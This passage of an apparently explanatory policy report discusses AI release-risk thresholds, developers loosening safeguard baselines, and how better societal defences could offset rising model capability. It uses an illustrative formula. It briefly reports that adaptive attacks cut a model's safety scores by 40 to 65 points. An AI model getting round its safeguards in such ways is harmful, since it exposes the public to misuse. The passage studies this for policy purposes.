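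Chinese developers have also added precautions, including Moonshot's cuts, Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's tiers. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was substantially safer than the previous version. However, attacks that adapted to the model's defences still lowered its safety scores by about 40 to 65 points out of 100, so much of this improvement might not stop a determined attacker.

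The Chinese government may add legal limits. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, according to ChinaTechNews. The measures were still open for public comment, and their effect on open-weight models would depend on whether officials treated a general-purpose model as such a tool.

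Some changes have gone the other way. OpenAI and Anthropic gave themselves more room to consider rivals' safeguards, and Google loosened one of its requirements for a baseline. An earlier version of Google's text, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, allowed it to lower security for a model that resembled widely available ones that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The September 2025 version, quoted by GovAI, refers instead to public models that "have weaker security applied". Google used to require some evidence that the models in its baseline were safe, but the new wording requires only that their developers protect them less well.

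Stricter rules also cannot undo earlier releases. If C had reached 70 and every developer then adopted a limit of 50, C would still be 70.

### Whether better defences can lower the risk

Total risk can still fall when C stays the same or rises, because it also depends on how well people defend themselves. Thinking Machines Lab divides the release decision into two questions, whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. If defences improve, a developer might reasonably publish a model that it had held back.

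A simplified formula shows the idea:

risk = dangerous capability × share of targets without adequate protection

Suppose capability is 40 and half of all targets are poorly protected, so that risk, the product of the two, is 20. Capability then rises to 52, but companies repair their software and the unprotected share falls to 35%, which lowers the risk to 18.2. If the share had fallen only to 45%, the risk would have risen to 23.4. The share has to fall to about 38% to offset the rise in capability. These numbers are illustrative, and real attacks do not become more harmful in exact proportion to a test score.

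Petropoulos and colleagues suggest stronger cybersecurity standards for essential services and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also protect people against models that are already public, which no release rule can do. Open-weight models can also help with defense. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek's policy counts this benefit, since security teams can run the models on their own systems and outside developers can use them to build new safety tools.

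Defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but Thinking Machines Lab recognises that wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse them. It proposes monitored services and vetting of defenders before full release. These stages must be short enough that the lessons are still useful, but long enough for people to act on them. That is difficult when a developer's score on an exploit test can rise from 33.3% to 81% in about three months, while a hospital may need longer to replace an old computer system.

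A developer could also cite better defences as an excuse for raising its risk limit when its real reason is to match a rival's model. A developer that relies on better defences should therefore raise its limit only after someone has measured the improvement, and should lower it again if defences get worse.
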